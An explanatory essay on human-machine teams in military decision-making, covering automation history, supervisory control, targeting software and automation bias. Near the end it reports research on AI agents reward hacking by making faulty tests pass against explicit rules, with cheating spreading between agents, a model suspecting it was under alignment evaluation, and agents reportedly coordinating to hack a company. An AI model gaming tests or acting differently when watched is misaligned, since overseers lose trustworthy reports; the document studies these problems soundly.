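# Human-machine teams in defence and security: how AI teammates upset the division of labour in high-stakes decisions

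## What a human-machine team is and how its work was meant to be divided

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more partly self-directing machines that depend on each other for a shared task and can shift work between them. Armed forces and security agencies use the phrase for arrangements ranging from a pilot flying alongside uncrewed aircraft to an analyst questioning a language model. Research on such teams draws on computer science, human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) and, because the decisions can kill people, law and ethics. Much of the vocabulary is older than modern AI and comes from jobs like air traffic control and undersea repair, where engineers wanted to decide in advance which tasks to give the machine.

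In an ordinary military case, software searches drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images and displays a list of proposed targets, each with a location, a category and a confidence score. An officer at a screen in a headquarters looks at each entry and approves or rejects it.

In the usual account, much of which dates back to 1951, the software contributes processing because it can get through more material than any staff could. The officer contributes judgement, deciding whether the thing in the picture is what the label says, whether it matters to the operation, who else is nearby, and whether a strike would be lawful. The account also assumes that these contributions stay separate, so that after a bad strike an investigator could ask whether the data or the judgement was at fault.

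### Who does what better

That year, a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts was planning research for a future air traffic control system. They had to advise which jobs should go to human controllers and which to equipment, so they drew up eleven comparisons between people and machines.

They thought people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

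Fitts's group qualified its list, which, read literally, would mean automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person. The group admitted that it could not foresee what machines engineers would build. It thought people made poor monitors of automatic equipment, because they grow bored and lose track, and suggested that machines should generally monitor people instead. It also proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. In the targeting case, it is not obvious who that is, because the officer knows the commander's purpose and something of the law but has seen only the items the software listed.

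Fitts recognised by 1962 that the division between the two columns would change. He reasoned that once psychologists could model mathematically how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a device that performs it too. The entry on induction has probably dated worst. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but machine learning now draws general rules from large numbers of examples.

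Official thinking still draws on the 1951 list. In May 2024 the UK government released a concept note on how people and machines make decisions together, to inform its work on future military command. According to the note, when decisions are neither human-only nor fully autonomous, people provide the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and generate recommendations. In support, it quotes a 2002 article, worded much like the 1951 list, in which people improvise, judge and reason inductively, while machines respond quickly, do routine work and reason deductively. The resulting division is slightly odd, because it assigns pattern-finding, a human strength in 1951, to machines but leaves induction with people.

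### The supervisor and the scale

Fitts's list is of little help once the work has begun and the person and the machine have to deal with each other. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the main answer, supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes when it goes wrong. The model was the workplace. A supervisor gives general directions, subordinates turn them into detailed action, and they report back in summary. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, set out Sheridan's five roles for the supervisor, in order of time:

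1. Plan what to do and how.
2. Teach the computer the plan, usually by programming it.
3. Monitor the automatic action for failures.
4. Intervene, either to take over once the machine has reached the goal or to interrupt it in an emergency.
5. Learn from the experience for next time.

A remote-controlled arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s shows how this worked. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator first worked out the steps, then guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator entered the rest as short commands to grip, make half a turn and pull back. If the pull met more than a set amount of force, the nut was still on, and the program repeated the commands. The arm ran this routine by itself while the operator watched. The operator could take back control at once by tugging the control stick, or halt everything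 with a stop button, and could edit the stored program afterwards. Because the operator had written every step that the arm took alone, the operator could tell when it had gone wrong.

The levels of automation came out of the same kind of work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where they faced serious risks, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed unaided. Partial automation offered some of the benefit in the meantime, and the scale described the degree of automation. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce its ten levels, which run roughly as follows.

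| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
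| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

The officer's screen could look the same at levels 3, 4 and 5. If the software lists several candidates and marks one as the best, the arrangement is at level 3. If it shows a single target and the officer must order the strike through a separate channel, it is at level 4. If the officer's click of approval sends the coordinates to a weapon, it is at level 5.

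Before the list appeared, the software had already sorted a mass of detections and dropped most of them without anyone's approval. That step is closer to level 9, because the computer determined which detections the officer would see. A single number therefore describes the case badly, and later researchers began rating the stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

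Military organisations, including the US Army, have long used the scale. However, Tsamados and colleagues find no proper guidance on adapting it to different settings, and report that even its creators came to rely on it less. Supervisory control has also failed in practice, sometimes fatally, when supervisors lost track of what the machine was doing.

Debates about weapons rely on three coarser categories. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, *on the loop* if an operator oversees the weapon and can override it, and *out of the loop* if the weapon needs no human input. These correspond loosely to level 5 and below, level 6, and level 7 and above. The officer who approves each target is in the loop whether the review takes an hour or ten seconds, because the term means only that somebody must approve. Tsamados and colleagues point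 out that the categories have spread widely without any operational framework for what each one requires in a given setting.

Strictly speaking, the loop categories describe weapons, whereas the software in this case is a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends options to a person who formally decides. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew an early distinction between a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice, and a controlling computer, which takes commands and acts on the world. A second person could fill the decision aid's role. Sheridan compared the aid to an organisation's policy or research staff and the controller to its command staff.

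The first computerised aids were used for work without great time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and prospecting for minerals. Sheridan noted plans to bring them into nuclear power plants and the control of gas-well blowouts, where the operator has to act fast and lives are at risk. Targeting involves the same pressures, and an aid's influence there depends heavily on how much time the operator has to question its advice.

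### When a machine counts as a teammate

None of this yet amounts to a team. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* draws on decades of work on human teams, including submarine crews, Antarctic parties and tactical units. In that tradition, a team has at least two members who share a goal, have assigned roles and depend on each other, and its performance is more than the sum of what each member does. A rifle, a helmet or a map is not a team member, even if a soldier relies heavily on it. Nor are people a team if they each report separately to a superior officer and get separate orders back. The target list looks much like that second arrangement, because the software sends its results to an officer, who decides, and neither adjusts to the other.

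Two further conditions separate a team from a well-run reporting line. Communication must go both ways and cover goals and reasons as well as results, and roles must be able to change during the task. Tsamados and colleagues reserve the term "human-machine teaming" for arrangements in which the division of tasks adapts as the work proceeds and the result comes from the collaboration. Such arrangements require a machine with some capacity to govern itself.

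Suppose the officer asks why the software has labelled a lorry park as an ammunition depot. The software cites mainly heat traces at night, and adds that cloud hid the site on half the passes. The officer takes over identifying the site and sets the software to track the vehicles leaving it. An hour later the software alerts the officer that one vehicle is following the route of an aid convoy, and the officer changes the plan. The officer and the software have passed both information and work to each other. This would be a team in the strict sense even if the officer kept sole authority to approve a strike. The National Academies committee rejects the idea that teammates must be equal in authority or responsibility, and notes general agreement in the research that a human should be in charge.

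A machine also does not have to work the way a person does. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside soldiers and police, and the dogs did not have to search as a human would.

Designers of software agents want a machine teammate to be observable, predictable and directable. It is *observable* if the others can see its status, intentions and knowledge, as when the officer could find out about the cloud. It is *predictable* if others can count on its behaviour when they plan their own, so that the officer can leave the vehicles to the software and attend to something else. It is *directable* if others can redirect it during the task and it can redirect them, as it did with the convoy alert. Tsamados and colleagues would add commitment and team conventions. A committed teammate holds to a course of action, so a departure from it stands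 out as a possible malfunction or attack. Conventions build up as a team works together repeatedly.

Common usage is much looser. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, separates three terms. Human-machine interaction is communication through an interface; collaboration is work toward shared goals; teaming is a partnership in pursuit of a shared objective. The last two are hard to tell apart as worded, and the survey rates teaming as needing only low to medium autonomy, which fits poorly with the stricter definition. Its military example of teaming is AI decision support for surveillance, target recognition and adjustments of strategy, so the officer's target list would probably qualify. The UK government note is looser still in places. It credits "teaming" with letting a commander manage and analyse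 large data sets, which is also possible with a good database.

A planner who hears the word "team" may expect mutual support, back-up and a partner that will flag its own limits. A target list offers none of these unless somebody has built them in. Some researchers object to calling any machine a teammate, partly for this reason.

Current systems may not meet the strict definition. The National Academies committee judged that the AI of its day fell well short of an effective teammate, and defended the term largely as a goal for designers. Tsamados and colleagues hold that systems built on foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as large language models) have the necessary autonomy. They think a shared understanding of the task is the hardest requirement for these systems to meet, because their internal workings are difficult to interpret and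 their behaviour is difficult to predict. If they are right, these systems are much further along in autonomy than in observability and predictability.

### What armed forces hope to gain

The official case for teaming is mostly about information. According to the UK government note, operational decisions depend on collecting and processing vast amounts of data from every domain of war, which arrives faster and in greater quantity than people can absorb. Machines would let commanders keep up, cover more ground and focus their limited attention on the uncertain parts of a problem, where experience and intuition matter most. The note calls the growing use of teaming in decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". The National Academies committee also expects real teams to adapt better to changing demands and to have members who can support and cover for one another.

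Data overload is a strong reason to use the software but a weaker reason for the division of labour that goes with it. If the data come too fast for a staff to read, the officer cannot check every entry in the software's reading against the data either. The officer can only check the summary and draw on whatever they happen to know from elsewhere. The UK note partly acknowledges this with the example of a driver who confirms a navigation instruction by glancing at a street sign, a check that is easy only while the data sets are small and the decisions simple.

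The National Academies committee likewise says that the common assumption that a team will outperform its members holds only under certain conditions. Buying the software is not enough, because people must also be able to understand and predict the AI system, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time.

Most of them depend on things outside both the software and the officer, which is why many researchers treat people, machines, rules and organisation as one socio-technical system whose behaviour depends on how they interact. In the targeting case, the outcome depends partly on how many proposals the officer must clear in a shift, who keeps the list of protected sites up to date, what training the officer had, and whether the officer has to explain rejections to a superior. The UK note mentions that authority in rigid hierarchies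 can also influence military judgement. Testing the software's accuracy on stored images would not measure any of these influences. Tsamados and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how people and AI systems perform together, in realistic simulations or contained trials, before anyone decides how much authority each should have.

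## Why a fixed division of tasks stops working

Fitts's list can lead a planner to make the substitution error, which is to move tasks between the list's two columns as if a machine could take over one task without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that refining such lists will not help people and machines coordinate, because automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines get along together.

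### The tasks left over

Suppose an analyst has to decide whether a building is an ammunition depot. Without the software, the analyst spends several days watching drone video of the district, most of it militarily irrelevant. When a lorry backs up to the building at night, the analyst already knows that the bakery next door takes flour deliveries at that hour. The decision takes a minute, but it relies on what the analyst learned over those days.

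Now the software does the tedious work of screening the video and sends an officer the building with a label and a confidence score. The officer still makes the judgement but has never seen the bakery, so must decide whether to believe the label. That requires knowing how the software goes wrong, which officers did not learn in the old job. If the software finds buildings faster than analysts did, the officer also makes many more of these decisions in a shift. In a few years the post may go to people who have never watched a district.

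Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described much the same change in industrial process plants and on flight decks. When designers thought operators were unreliable, they automated whatever they could and left operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate. In practice, operators had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Automation made it harder for operators to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the bad readings come from the fault or from their own handling. Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, which they gain by trying things and seeing what happens. Manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who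 takes over in an emergency has no time for this. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Monitoring an automated process is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process.

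Bainbridge thought that what the human monitor has to check was a more serious problem. The plant owner installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. For the same reasons, the person monitoring it cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the person could assess them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and an officer with too much data to check is in a similar position.

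The paper is a short argument about industrial plants, and parts of it apply only loosely to military targeting. A plant operator who opens a valve usually sees the result, but an officer who approves a strike may never learn whether the building held ammunition. The officer therefore probably has even less chance to build skill through feedback.

*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, keeps a more careful version of the old division. It argues that AI does not simply replace human decision-making, and that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as machine learning makes statistical prediction easier. That may well be right, but a greater need for judgement does not ensure that people will have it. If Bainbridge is right, automating prediction removes some of the practice through which people learned to judge.

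### The argument against supervision

Tsamados and colleagues apply this thinking to AI, starting with four limits of supervisory control that already existed in older automation.

Supervisors who rarely act lose situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Their skills weaken, they become complacent, and they are less ready for each new failure. Organisations often respond to slow human intervention by automating more, which makes the problem worse.

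Supervision also depends on a fixed division of tasks, which a small change in the environment can disrupt. One proposal is to specify in advance the conditions, including moral ones, under which a system may operate, and to call in a responsible person whenever those conditions no longer hold. Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a complex environment, where many of the relevant conditions are unknown or changing.

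Trust also causes problems, because the longer a system has performed well, the more readily its operators accept its output, even when it contradicts their own experience.

The fourth limit concerns the kind of risk supervisors are meant to control. In *performance control*, a person steps in because the system has malfunctioned. In *socio-legal control*, a person recognises that a decision needs legal or social judgement the system cannot supply, and somebody who can answer for it. These aims can conflict. An officer who halts the target list for twenty minutes to find out about the bakery is exercising socio-legal control, but will look slow on any measure of output. Tsamados and colleagues find that designs and procedures favour performance control because performance is easier to define.

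Foundation models, in their account, add five difficulties:

1. The models process data at a speed and scale that no person can monitor, interpret and correct in time.
2. They cannot reliably recognise and report which tasks are beyond them, so the operator does not know when to step in.
3. They can respond differently to the same request, so the operator has no fixed picture of normal behaviour against which a fault would stand out.
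4. Designers struggle to build a display that reveals enough about the model's state and uncertainty without swamping the person who reads it.
5. Operators feel less in control of the outcome. They then monitor it less well, and feel less responsible for it.

These models also do not fit Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, on which a machine that does more depends less on people. A language model can do far more than the remote-controlled arm of the 1970s, yet it depends on people to write its prompts, check its answers and try again when the answers are bad. Tsamados and colleagues think supervisory control cannot easily accommodate a system that is both more automated and more dependent.

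One of their premises is out of date. In 2024 they gave a "lack of reasoning and planning capabilities" as one reason why foundation models struggle to share an understanding of a task with people. The evaluation organisation METR tests whether models can complete tasks, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers, which they could not do without planning.

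The claim that these models make poor partners because they cannot think ahead is clearly outdated, but most of the argument does not depend on it. Better planning gives the supervisor more to check, since a day's skilled work by an agent involves a day's worth of choices. It does not make the model's internal workings easier to understand, its behaviour more uniform or the operator's sense of control stronger. The second difficulty on the list is harder to assess, because a model that reasons well might also describe its own limits better.

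### A list of strengths that keeps changing

The METR figures also count against any fixed list of what people do better, though the oldest entry, judgement, arguably still stands. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, it is partly true that machines handle what can be checked and people handle the rest.

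In real work, the split between calculation and judgement does not always predict which tasks AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) completed research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A separate breakdown by type of task gave 79% for monitoring the training of new models but 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones, though both are technical jobs. Monitoring, which the agents did well, is also the job that supervisory control gives to the person.

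In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the benchmark trend exaggerates the change because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. Naam also argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability in the company's own research grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam may be right about the pace, but OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months. Neither the benchmarks nor OpenAI's figures measure performance in intelligence analysis or military planning, but they suggest that a training course built around what the software could not do in March might need rewriting by the autumn.

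### Control as something the team produces

Tsamados and colleagues call supervision *negative control* because the person intervenes only to correct the machine after something has gone wrong. They propose *positive control*, in which the person helps shape what the system does throughout the task and control comes from their collaboration. Positive control has four requirements.

The people and machines need a shared representation of the task, their roles, and each other's abilities and limits, so that a teammate can recognise behaviour the team did not expect. They also need two-way communication that covers the machine's malfunctions and the person's mental and emotional state, so that authority can shift when one of them is in trouble. The other two requirements are commitment and conventions, as in the description of a good teammate. Conventions can also help with control, because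 after many deployments a team may have learned which circumstances should automatically restrict the machine, including some that nobody could list beforehand.

There are four obstacles, the largest of which is a lack of realistic testing. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of which used laboratory simulations or computer games. Most studies also cover too short a period to show how conventions develop over months. The second obstacle is cost, because a system that keeps producing new behaviour needs elaborate trials and, often, more computing power than many researchers can afford. Third, researchers lack clear variables for deciding whether a team is behaving lawfully and acceptably. Finally, organisations have to decide how much risk they will accept before they choose a method of control. For some tasks, they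 may accept so little that AI is not worth using, however good the human control.

The evidence against supervision, which comes from accidents and decades of human-factors research, is much stronger than the evidence for replacing it with teaming. Most research on teaming has focused on whether teams perform better and treated control as a side issue. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that the case for teaming is a hypothesis, and that supervision could become the main approach again if developers moved to AI that is easier to explain and predict.

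Conventions take time to form, and they depend on the partner staying roughly the same. But providers regularly update foundation models, users fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples), and some systems keep learning in use. A crew that has spent six months learning when to doubt its software may suddenly have to work with a version that fails in different situations.

### Unforeseeable is different from wrong

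The predictability problem underlies several of these difficulties. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The problem is that a system's results, whether correct or incorrect, are difficult to foresee at the time of deployment.

A predictable error can be easier for staff to handle than an unexpected correct result. If a sensor always places objects forty metres too far north, staff who know about the fault can subtract forty metres. But suppose the software, built to find vehicles, correctly identifies an enemy command post from the pattern of cars outside a clinic. The result follows from how the software works, but nobody planned for it to point to a clinic. The officer who receives it has no procedure for checking it and perhaps ten minutes to work one out.

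Taddeo and colleagues are particularly concerned about the second kind of result, which is formally correct but unwanted. They argue that designing, building and deploying an AI system involves so many steps that nobody can account for every source of error or new behaviour. Even if the developers make no detectable mistake, the system could produce results in use that nobody could have foreseen.

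For the same reason, a low error rate does not solve the problem. If software labels 95 of every 100 buildings correctly, the officer knows roughly how many mistakes to expect, but not which labels are wrong or which correct ones will cause trouble. Taddeo and colleagues conclude that governance should treat the whole human-machine team as a single unit, because the consequences depend on what people do with the output.

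### Why testing the machine alone does not predict the team

To predict how a team will behave, engineers need to know how the people will respond to the software's output and how the software will then respond to them.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) treats the person and the machine as each running a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The loops meet wherever one passes information to the other. The paper's worked example is an imaginary AI assistant for air traffic control, based on a real incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a high and complex workload missed a chance to land it sooner.

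In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller studies the traffic and works out where to fit it in. The assistant does the same and displays a recommended landing order, which the controller may accept or ignore. Suppose small changes in the incoming data alter this order while the controller is still reading it. Each version could be a good answer to the data at that moment, so the assistant might do well in an accuracy test, but the controller cannot use it. After a few such episodes, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, including the good ones. A controller who is too busy to work them out may instead accept them without understanding them.

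Another component can absorb this instability if it ignores small fluctuations, or may amplify it if it is itself unstable. Larwood and colleagues therefore want engineers to trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects before the system is built. Besides the machine's accuracy, they suggest checking whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gets the same response, how much a small change in input matters, how it reports uncertainty, and how well it performs near the limits of the conditions it was built for. The method is systematic, but they have only illustrated it, not shown that it predicts failures in a working control room.

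Computer assistance can even make performance worse, as it did in an experiment by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and they also had to check the computer.

In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) make the general point that analysing each component separately can miss properties that appear only when people and machines interact. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) likewise wants armed forces to judge AI by how well it fits the thinking of the team using it, and to rely less on the model's reliability alone.

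Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a simulation of such interactions. In their scenario, a planner and an AI system have an hour to assess whether disabling a coastal city's air-defence network by cyberattack would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The simulation tracks the planner's expertise and workload, the AI's competence and authority, the trust between them and their shared awareness of the situation. Each affects some of the others. The AI's authority, for instance, changes at this rate:

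*change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty*

Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty about the environment at 0.35. These values give 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority rises. The last two terms happen to cancel, so the increase comes from trust.

For the first half hour, the planner and the AI learn from each other and the workload stays manageable. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight process can reduce the AI's autonomy, and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The estimated military advantage collapses too, because it depends partly on that authority. The balance favours the attack for only 44% of the hour, which fails the model's legal test, so the team has to delay.

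The 44% has no meaning outside the simulation, because Maathuis and Cools chose the weights and starting values themselves. The workload equation, as printed, also makes the planner's load fall faster the more work they do by hand, which looks like a mistake. The simulation is useful for its mechanism, in which trust, authority and uncertainty act on each other and cause the collapse. Testing the AI's competence separately would give no warning of this.

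Testing the whole team would catch more, but the results would not stay valid for long. A model update changes a member of the team. A move from desert to city, or from a quiet month to a busy one, changes the inputs and the time available to check them.

The most capable models may also behave differently in tests than in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

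### How company changes a machine's behaviour

A machine can also behave differently once it has teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The experiments examined reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

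In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, and they could still see it after the cheat was rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly when the cheat had not been marked as accepted. After a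 warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. When the agents went on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In a different experiment, however, agents saw an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation. On the next problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record.

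The rates depend heavily on the model. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. But Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case outside the laboratory that points the same way, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Anderson concludes that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups.

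Vaid's experiments tested only machines working with other machines, so they cannot show how a mixed team would behave. An officer's approval in a shared log might encourage shortcuts, as the automatic label did, or an officer who asked awkward questions might stop them. If several agents prepare a target list together before any officer sees it, Vaid's set-up is closer to that earlier stage. Testing each of those agents alone could miss the effect entirely.

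## How working with a machine changes human judgement

People's judgement also changes when they work with a machine for long enough. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the targeting software but came round to it. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

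Manson was discussing the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that combines intelligence feeds and helps US military staff find and rank targets. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before developers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. One person reviewing all 5,000 around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each, though presumably many people share the work.

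The story is an illustration and does not show how often this happens, or that the targeter was wrong to click. Accepting the proposals quickly might have been reasonable if almost all of them were sound. Trust is *calibrated* when a person's reliance on a machine matches how reliable it is in that situation. Judging whether the targeter's trust was calibrated would require knowing how many bad proposals he saw and how many of those he accepted. Experimenters can count both because they decide which advice is wrong.

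### From less work to more dependence

Human-factors researchers often describe the change as a chain of effects, though the evidence is better for some links than for others. The machine takes over the active work, which weakens the person's situational awareness. The person then notices faults later, loses skill through lack of practice, and depends on the machine more. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) lists weaker situational awareness, skill decay and badly calibrated trust among the known drawbacks of autonomous systems.

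Decades of research support the link from less work to weaker awareness, including Bainbridge's work on process plants, where operators lost their feel for the process once they no longer ran it by hand.

There is also some evidence that people with a better grasp of the task catch more faults. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false information in a language model's answers and recorded users' mouse and keyboard activity. Users who mostly avoided the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the model's answer and then work more independently. Users who absorbed it kept going back to the model's answer throughout the task. However, careful people may both read the task properly and catch errors, without one causing the other.

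People find it harder to catch a machine's faults when the machine is very reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

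Lo Bue and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann on loss of skill, which found that flight-deck automation eroded airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. Flying by hand is a physical skill, and it is less clear how quickly an analyst would lose the ability to spot a suspicious building.

The best evidence that less skilled people depend more on the machine comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

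| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were good, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not notice a loss of skill. When the suggestions were bad, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of the ratings wrong.

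The experiment compares different people, however, so it does not show that one person relies more on a machine as their own skill fades. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, does not show this either. A clear majority of the engineers said they frequently relied on language models instead of colleagues or meetings. Most also said they would not put the models' code into production without human review. These are self-reports, and the engineers might prefer the models only because the models answer faster. None of these studies follows the same people through every step, so the full chain is an inference from evidence about its parts.

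### Different ways to misjudge a machine

Suppose the officer from the earlier sections is shown a building labelled "ammunition depot, 87%". The officer could mishandle the label in several ways, which need different remedies.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The officer can see flour sacks in the video but approves the strike because the software labels the target a depot. Researchers call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, the officer fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the officer never asks about the clinic next door if the software does not flag it.

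*Complacency* means failing to keep watch. After weeks of accurate labels, the officer stops opening the video and never sees the sacks. Complacency often leads to automation bias, but an officer can also defer to the label after studying the video closely.

*Unjustified distrust*, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. It can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their Aegis system's correct identification. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports a milder case, in which 57 computer science students assessed recommendations from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and tended to disagree with those they thought came from an AI system. Students with more security expertise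 were more inclined to agree with the recommendations, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

*Anchoring* means that a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they see. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* raises this concern about software that labels an essay "AI content: 87%", because the figure may set a teacher's starting point before they have read the essay. Likewise, an officer who first sees that the software has labelled a building a depot may ask whether it *could* be one, which most large buildings could, and never ask what it is. This can happen even to an officer who looks at all the evidence and has no special faith in the software.

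Telling officers to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it would probably increase distrust and would do little about anchoring. Hiding the label until the officer has written down an answer would prevent anchoring, but it would not stop the officer from dropping that answer as soon as the label appears.

More human involvement is not always better. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Calibrated trust here means watching the computer closely without intervening.

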